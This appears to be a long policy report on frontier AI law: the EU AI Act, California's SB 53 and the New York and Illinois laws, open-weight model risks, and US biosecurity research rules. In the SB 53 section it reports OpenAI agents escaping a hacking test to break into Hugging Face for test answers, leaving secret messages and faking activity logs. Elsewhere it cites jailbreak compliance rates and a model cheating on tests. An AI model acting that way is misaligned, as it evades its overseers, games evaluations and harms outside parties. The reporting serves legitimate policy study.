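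The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings would be politically difficult because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

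### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act didn't apply. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that models at this stage fall outside the Act. On that reading, if an unreleased model breaks into a stranger's servers, its developer has not broken the Act's rules on systemic risk, though the break-in may violate computer-crime law.

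Another exemption, in Article 2(6), helps the companies less. It covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that "sole" excludes a model with any commercial purpose, and compares the wording with the EU's chemicals law. That law treats small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research, and work on scaling up production as product development. By that analogy, a security test of a model intended for sale looks like product development, and an agent loose on the internet does not seem to be under controlled conditions.

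The Commission also has some good arguments that the Act applies before a model's release. Article 55, which sets out the duties for the top tier, covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires notification as soon as a company knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which would make little sense if the Act ignored models until their release. The Code of Practice refers to a model's entire life, including the period before it reaches the market. If a company later sells the model in the EU, the Commission can argue that the company should have managed the model's risks during testing. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

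Pistillo suggests that a company's use of its own models could also bring them under the Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This would cover some models that the public never sees. The argument is weaker for an American company testing its models in the United States, because Article 3 defines "putting into service" as supply to a deployer or for the company's own use "in the Union".

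Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The policy is sensible, but its legal basis is doubtful. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that escapes hasn't been supplied. Article 2(8)'s exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but Article 3 describes such testing as a way of gathering data outside the laboratory, which suggests a planned trial rather than an accident.

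The Commission would therefore do better to rely on the duty to manage risks during development. Its case will depend on which models were involved and whether the companies sold them in the EU, so Virkkunen's question about the models may matter more than the one about the number of incidents. Labs discover dangerous abilities by running tests like these, and they might run fewer if the exemption were read so narrowly that each test required the full precautions for a commercial release. But requiring a lab to check that its test environment is cut off from the internet would hinder research very little.

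### Military and national-security uses

The Act also excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor sells or uses them. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* gives the reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law governs defence.

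The word "exclusively" narrows this gap for general-purpose models. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the duties for the top tier, because the model has civilian customers. But the Act doesn't cover a targeting system that the army builds on that model, or a system that a company makes for a defence ministry and offers to nobody else. The Act can therefore require a developer to test whether its model helps criminals attack a power station, but it can't regulate a government's use of the model to plan such an attack. It does little to address Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint about surveillance and targeting.

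In practice, national security, which the Act excludes, is also difficult to separate from public security, which it covers, according to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog. For example, a police force and an intelligence service might use the same tool to follow the same suspect. The analysis adds that other laws may limit the exclusion and that a future court ruling could narrow it.

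## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Frontier developers' current duties under American law come from three states, whose laws all draw partly on a California bill that never took effect.

### SB 1047 and the expert report

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the bill would mainly have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. It would also have made them liable for harm, but only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California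 Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*).

Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders opposed it too. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom had a point, but if a threshold misses dangerous small models, the law should cover them as well as the large ones.

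Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own precautions and outsiders would check them. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the group agreed with Newsom that regulators should not rely on a model's size alone. The group wanted them also to consider evaluations of the model's risk and its "downstream footprint", roughly how far its effects spread. Stein and Harris complained that the report barely touched on liability.

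Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law carries out the "trust" half of the advice better than the "verify" half, because it doesn't require outside audits. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill Newsom vetoed.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so they can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so the term doesn't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses a little computing power to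 retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies. But a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties even if it trained the world's most capable model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

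"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
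- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The cyberattack clause seems to exclude attacks in which a human supervises the model, a limit that Biden's order did not have. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, for example, the clause would probably not cover the attack, however much damage it did.

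### Duties and penalties

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The state sets no minimum standard of safety, but the company must follow its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger lines.

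California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is disputed.

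Developers have 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not necessarily have to report under this law that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model.

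The law protects employees who work on these risks. Companies may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

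Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law. The penalties apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It should favour tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to amend the law to adopt any update, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

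*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's design for leaving companies room to experiment and letting lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks, but this defence holds only if the state learns about those risks.

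### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the bill's original definitions. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The compute threshold for a frontier model was again 10^26 operations. A smaller model also counted as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing one.

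Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and brought the text close to California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

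New York gave up useful coverage for the sake of uniformity. The cost floor would have covered well-funded start-ups with no sales, and the distillation clause would have covered small models that acquire a large model's abilities. Hochul's complaint has some merit when applied to the distillation clause, however, because companies might have struggled to work out which spending counted as distillation.

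New York did keep a stronger regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and enforce them. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers must file disclosure statements and help pay for supervision.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally required audits too, so Illinois restored a requirement that both California and New York had dropped.

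Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, so they could find that it kept its promises without finding that the promises were good enough. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The fines match New York's.

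### The first test of SB 53

Of the three laws, only California's is in force. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a secure portal for incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. The office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how much companies have reported.

The most serious incident so far did not have to be reported under the law, according to the state. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their ability accurately. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been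 injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The state's reading is debatable. SB 53 also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local, citing an investigation by the nonprofit METR, reports that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its developer, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. The state would still have had to show the increased risk.

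Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener, then running for Congress, believed that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Nobody can know whether the bill's audits would have prevented the hack, but the public might have learned more from them. METR's researchers could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

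On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He claims that the company's practices are a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes and take away the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and wants $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. California's biggest case against a frontier developer therefore rests on general business and nuisance law, which the state could have used without SB 53.

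The hack also changed Newsom's position. In September he signed two laws setting standards for independent AI auditors and asked for proposals that included a kill switch, which had been part of the bill he vetoed. Under the recommendations published on 18 November, companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours, the state would license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, and officials could order an emergency shutdown (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The legislature has not yet acted on them.

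### The federal challenge

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a policy framework.

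Neither document can cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that Congress can override state law by statute, as it did for airline prices, while the task force has to win in court.

Court cases have so far given little indication of how a state frontier law would fare. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that it violated free speech and regulated conduct outside the state. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing instead that the law itself required discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint didn't mention effects on interstate business, even though the main objection in the order was to the patchwork of state laws. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any ruling. In September a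 federal judge refused to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

There is still a serious argument for a single federal rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rule for people who never elected its legislators. Each new state law can also require its own filings and auditors. The agencies that know most about foreign hackers and weapons are federal. Some supporters of regulation agree. Anthropic backed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports, and Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still thinks regulation should be federal.

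The states answer that the federal government hasn't acted. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener calls it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same. The states' laws have also become so similar that *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls them "essentially a national framework". SB 53 also makes some allowance for federal interests. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

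Congress could settle whether states may regulate model development. Pending bills range from a temporary bar on such state laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. The states have the better case for the three laws as they now stand, because much of what a company writes to comply with California's law should also serve in New York and Illinois. Their case will weaken if the laws diverge. If California ordered an emergency shutdown of a model, hospitals in Texas or a federal agency that depend on it could lose access, a much greater burden on the rest of the country than another safety report.

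## Open-weight models

An emergency shutdown works only if someone still controls the model, and nobody can switch off the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. The US government has so far left developers free to publish weights, and its official case for this policy rests on a review from 2024, when models could do much less.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

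A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, choose its customers or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A regulator can fine the developer after the release but cannot recover the weights by doing so.

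A researcher who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas companies change and retire their closed models. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires examining the numbers inside a model as it runs. A hospital can use an open-weight model on patients' records without sending them to another company. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't repeat the training, but they can use the weights to check a developer's claims. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

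Open-weight models are also cheaper than closed ones. AISI calculated the cost per task for pairs of models, using tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

### The 2024 review and marginal risk

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its study of open weights, which Biden's order had requested. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and simply promoting openness.

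NTIA judged the options by marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risk already posed by closed models and other existing tools. If an open-weight model writes a fraudulent email no better than a closed one does, publishing it adds little risk of fraud. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring. It acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

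The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* sets out the monitoring plan. Officials would measure how long open models take to match leading closed ones, develop benchmarks and definitions for deciding when to act, and keep enough experts in government to judge the evidence. If the evidence changed, the government could restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways.

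Marginal risk is the right test for a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so each passes, and after ten of them the total increase may be large. The result also depends on what companies in other countries have released. Once a Chinese company has published a model, an American company that publishes an equally capable one adds very little risk. That is a good argument against singling out American open models, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is acceptable.

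AI agents have also become more capable since 2024. NTIA's *Glossary* notes in a footnote that agents could not yet perform complex or open-ended tasks independently. Two years later, British and American testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a well-protected company. NTIA's finding was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is weak evidence about whether restrictions would be justified now.

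The US government has followed the first half of the plan but done little about the second. A January 2025 export rule on model weights exempted open ones, and the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI measures the lag, but its evaluations don't set a threshold for government action. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. By contrast, the Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model's launch.

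### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that scored about as well as a new open one and compare the release dates. CAISI combines many benchmarks using a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results.

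When CAISI applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it found that the model performed as well as GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. CAISI also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

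Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gathers estimates based on Epoch's own index, which combines benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the index limited to hacking skills. AISI compares models by their success rates on 70 short cyber tasks and their progress through simulated networks.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
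|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | leading open models | general | about 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | leading open models since January | general | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
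| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

A fair estimate of the current gap in cyber abilities is about six months. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate has fallen from the range of 6 to 10 months it gave through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate for general abilities has risen slightly. The true gap may be wider than some of these figures, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

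CAISI also evaluates safeguards, and in September 2025 it found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did better and refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software. These tests used only prompts, so they do not show how the models would respond after an attacker retrained them.

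ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models gained that ability in an average of 20 tasks.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed that difference. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and in August delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay also gave selected security partners a little time with the model. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), found that simple techniques usually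 got past the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

Anthropic sells a competing product, and other tests have had more mixed results. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). But in a November test by another security company, A Security, GLM-5.3 and a small DeepSeek model matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding planted flaws in web applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). An average lag of six months can therefore include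 particular skills with almost no lag.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes their three main examples. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support. Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

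The chairs also cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its data leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers.

The chairs made 12 recommendations. They want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Other proposals include tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

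Uren calls the account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". Ordinary tests may miss problems in any AI model, not only in the Chinese models the chairs warn about. Test results differ a lot between Chinese models. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails or documents an AI agent reads, and none succeeded. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with American models too.

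The chairs have a stronger case on dependence. If American companies build their products on Chinese models and Chinese developers stop publishing new ones, those companies will be left with ageing software. Bans on government use would reduce that dependence a little, but they wouldn't prevent misuse, because criminals could still download the models.

### Do controls on American models push users to Chinese ones?

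RUSI warned that countries shut out of American models would turn to open-weight ones, and some American companies say the same about themselves. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, says their security company, Hacktron, began testing open models because they feared that the government would put a closed model under export controls, or that its developer would add hidden restrictions that stopped Hacktron from doing legitimate security work. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security asked whether cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models and cheap, capable PRC-developed alternatives". Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

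Most of the shift is due to price and other commercial factors rather than controls. The committees first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, two months before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5. The companies said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and lifting every control would not close the price gap. Controls probably matter most to security companies and foreign customers, who can lose access altogether.

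Uren's preferred remedy is for the United States to build up its own open-weight models. Judged by marginal risk, this would be fairly safe as long as the American models were no more capable than the Chinese ones already available, since a more capable model would give attackers new abilities.

### Whether a few months are enough to patch

Supporters of restricted access reply that the lag gives defenders time to repair their software, even if some users leave. There is good evidence that early access helps. Fasano and colleagues report that, before GLM-5.3 appeared, trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser.

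A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Open-weight models trail closed frontier models by about the same amount of time.

Attackers can also learn from the fix, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. They succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Publishing thousands of fixes therefore also helps attackers find the flaws, and a cheap open model can now turn some of those fixes into working attacks.

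The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made flaws easier to find and repair, and that installing the repairs is now the hard part. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to test each update on equipment it can't easily switch off, and some older machines no longer receive updates at all. Six months' warning therefore helps a hospital much less, unless someone pays for the staff and replacement equipment it needs to use that time.

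## AI models and the governance of biological research

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and someone who can handle them. Governments therefore have more places to intervene. Years before chatbots could discuss virology, the United States had rules for risky biological experiments and guidance for companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Since July 2026 the Trump administration has replaced both, and neither new policy restricts AI models.

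### From lists of pathogens to prohibited outcomes

The 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern listed pathogens and types of experiment. If a federally funded project matched the lists, a committee at the scientist's institution had to review it, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risks. On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. It also required officials to replace the 2024 policy and the rules on DNA orders within months.

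They missed both deadlines. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement research policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came out on 20 July 2026. It drops the lists and prohibits funding for work on any biological agent that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes:

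- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Scientists must state in writing whether their project could lead to any of these. If it might, a committee of at least five people at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and a single independent government body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

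The change has a clear advantage now that AI can help design organisms, because a rule about outcomes applies even to a new microbe that isn't on any list. But scientists can no longer look up whether the rules cover their work. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will scare people away from infectious-disease research altogether. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

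The policy says it allows the development of essential medical products, but the record so far supports the critics. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects stay on hold until the agencies have issued guidance and the new review system is running. The policy sets deadlines for guidance in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027.

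The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research hardly touches AI. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, remains permitted unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions begin when somebody proposes to make the design. There is good reason to draw the line there, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and a wider ban would restrict much harmless research. But the policy elsewhere counts dangerous information as a possible harm, and a scientist can send a finished design to a laboratory that takes no federal money. For now, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, as *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports.

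### Chatbots and biological models

Two kinds of AI model raise concern, for different reasons. A general chatbot can explain published methods and help with failed experiments, so people worry that it will make novices more capable. A biological model learns from DNA, proteins or other biological data and can propose new sequences. An expert might use one to design something that has never existed in nature, although a novice would get little from a string of DNA letters. The distinction is weakening, because AI agents can now operate specialised software for people who don't know how to use it.

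Biological models need far less computing power. Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is under a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 2% of the threshold in the state laws. The model also falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models because it generates DNA sequences rather than ordinary language. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which would have covered Evo 2, but Trump had already revoked the order. Neither the EU nor the states have written the targeted rules that Anderljung and colleagues thought would suit such narrow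 systems.

### Trials with novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR 2026). Nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work, so the research group Active Site ran a trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used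 in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

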